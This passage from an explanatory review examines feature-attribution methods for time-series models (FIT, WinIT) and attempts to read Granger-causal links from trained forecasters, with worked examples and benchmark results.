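The preprint has the same difficulty, because it also requires an input to score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. When x₂ = δx₁, both x₁ and x₂ meet that condition. The preprint's definition therefore leaves f₁ with no inputs that matter, although its diagram of this case shows x₂ driving the forecast. The definition can't be a complete standard for explaining a model, because it can give zero to the only value the model uses.

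Such data also can't show whether the older or the newer value actually drives the next one, however long the record. Granger's axiom against redundant information excludes this case.

### Filling gaps with plausible values

FIT and WinIT try to avoid impossible inputs by replacing missing values with draws from a learned conditional distribution. Neither needs the correct answer. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, for models that update a predicted probability as new measurements arrive. It has four steps:

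1. Measure how far the prediction moved when the latest measurements arrived, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. Keep the latest value of one input and draw the latest values of the others from a generator, a network trained to predict them from the past. The draws also take the kept value into account.
3. Average the model's predictions over the draws and measure how far this average still is from the full prediction.
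4. Subtract the second divergence from the first.

Suppose that new measurements raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 0.2 to 0.6, a divergence of 0.382. If the new heart rate alone, with the other measurements sampled rather than observed, gives an average risk of 0.5, the remaining divergence is 0.020. Its score is the difference, 0.362, so the heart rate accounts for nearly all of the change. FIT therefore measures how much an input can explain by itself. The July 2026 preprint instead describes the method as removing the input of interest.

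FIT scores each value only by its effect on the prediction made at the same moment, so it misses delayed effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduces WinIT to find them. WinIT replaces an input's values from some moment onwards with samples based on the past of that input and the other series, and records the change in a later prediction. It then repeats this starting one step later. The difference between the two changes is the input's score for the first moment, which WinIT averages over a window of later predictions.

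Leung and colleagues tested WinIT and FIT on artificial data in which a spike in one series changes the label. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well each method located the spike. When the label changed immediately, WinIT scored 1.00 and FIT 0.80. When it changed after a delay, WinIT scored 0.996 and FIT 0.002. On a harder dataset that switches between hidden states, WinIT scored 0.26, FIT 0.23 and Dynamask 0.28.

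These tests compare attributions with the rule that generated the labels, so they are fair only if the model learned that rule. Tonekaboni and colleagues' model probably did on the spike data, where its AUC was 0.99. No such rule is known for hospital records, so the team overwrote each patient's 50 highest-ranked measurements with earlier values. This lowered the AUC for predicting deaths by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.095 with the next best method's. But several other methods beat FIT for predicting treatments.

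Conditional draws also affect which time step is credited. Suppose WinIT's formula is applied to f₁ with x₂ = δx₁ and a perfect generator. Removing x₂ alone changes nothing, because the generator can recover it from x₁, so x₂ scores zero. Removing both values changes the forecast from βx₂ to the average, zero, so x₁ receives all the credit even though f₁ doesn't use it. This is a reasonable measure of when the information first arrived, but not of which value the model uses.

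The preprint's zeros for x₁ don't match this calculation, perhaps because WinIT is meant for models that output class probabilities, and these output a single number. The preprint's test of FIT is also uninformative, because with only one series, FIT's generator has no other inputs to sample. A method that always returned zero would match both FIT and WinIT in the table.

### Reading causes off a trained forecaster

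If a network forecasts many series well, it may have learned which of them Granger-cause which. In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality* (later retitled *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks*), Sultan and Ombao (2025) try to recover these relationships by measuring how much the past of one series reduces the forecast error for another. They train one network to forecast all the series, whereas earlier neural methods usually trained a separate network for each series and pushed unneeded input weights to zero. To test whether series i Granger-causes series j, they run the network many times with dropout active, both with the past of i and with that past set to zero. One of their scores is the share of runs in which removing the past of i raises the error for j.

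The method was tested on three artificial series with 1,000 observations each. The average AUC for finding the true links was 1.00 both when one series drove the other two and when two drove the third. It was 0.88 when the first drove the second and the second drove the third. Each figure comes from only three datasets. The method also found fewer links from frontal to temporal and central regions in brain recordings from ten people with Alzheimer's disease than in recordings from ten healthy people. The true links in these recordings are unknown, so this result can't confirm the method.

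Counting runs ignores the size of the effect. A series that lowers the error by 0.001 in every run gets the same score as one that lowers it by 1. In some versions, the network also trains with whole series missing at random, so it has seen such gaps before. In the others, the score depends on how the network responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on, as it did for f₃.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use sensitivities instead of error drops. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to forecast every series. They then measure how strongly each forecast responds to each past value, average the sizes of these responses over the data, and keep the k strongest for each series as its causes. They prove that a model that has learned the true conditional distribution responds to exactly the direct causes if:

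- hidden influences create no extra link between a series and values that don't directly cause it;
- every cause acts after a delay of at least one step;
- the model's window is long enough to include every cause;
- no effects cancel out so exactly that they leave no trace in the data.

The proof also requires the inputs to vary freely within a box-shaped region. This rules out x₂ = δx₁, so the problem with f₃ cannot arise. The shop's promotions fail the first condition because Christmas affects both promotions and sales. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* adds that responses to a cause must stay stable over time.

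Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, mostly with ten series. These are average F1 scores for the links found. DYNOTEARS fits a linear causal graph, and PCMCI uses tests of conditional independence:

| Data | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | PCMCI | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Nonlinear, monotonic | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Nonlinear, noise not additive | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
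| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The researchers attribute the fall from 0.95 to 0.60 to hidden variables, which they say lead the transformer to learn false links. A simpler explanation, which their figures support, is that the method selects three causes for each series, or 30 links in all, when only about 13 true links remained among the visible series. It found all of them, so no ranking could have scored much higher. Choosing k = 3 also helped in the other tests because the simulator gave each series three causes on average, a number that is unknown for real data.

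The theorem applies to any model that fits the data well enough, so the title overstates the role of transformers. A small multilayer perceptron beat the transformer on two of the three benchmarks based on air-quality, traffic and medical data. A good forecast also doesn't guarantee the right links. Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series, forecast new linear data fairly well without further training, but the links read from it were less accurate.

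Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, report stronger evidence against reading causes from forecasting models. They multiplied the input and output weights of Mamba, another type of sequence model, to score the strength of each link. On Lorenz-96, a simulated weather-like system with known links, this gave an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary Granger test and 0.99 for PCMCI. Weights are a cruder guide than sensitivities, so the result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem.

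About 60% of the advantage Mamba seemed to gain from added intervention data came simply from having more data. The rest disappeared under standard interventions that held a variable constant.

Their climate data show that such rankings can depend heavily on which links are counted as causal. The list of causal links originally included those between an index of Pacific sea temperature and the Southern Oscillation Index, which record the same physical signal with opposite signs. With these links included, the Granger test ranked first of six methods, with an AUC of 0.82. When the researchers removed them, it ranked last, with 0.61.
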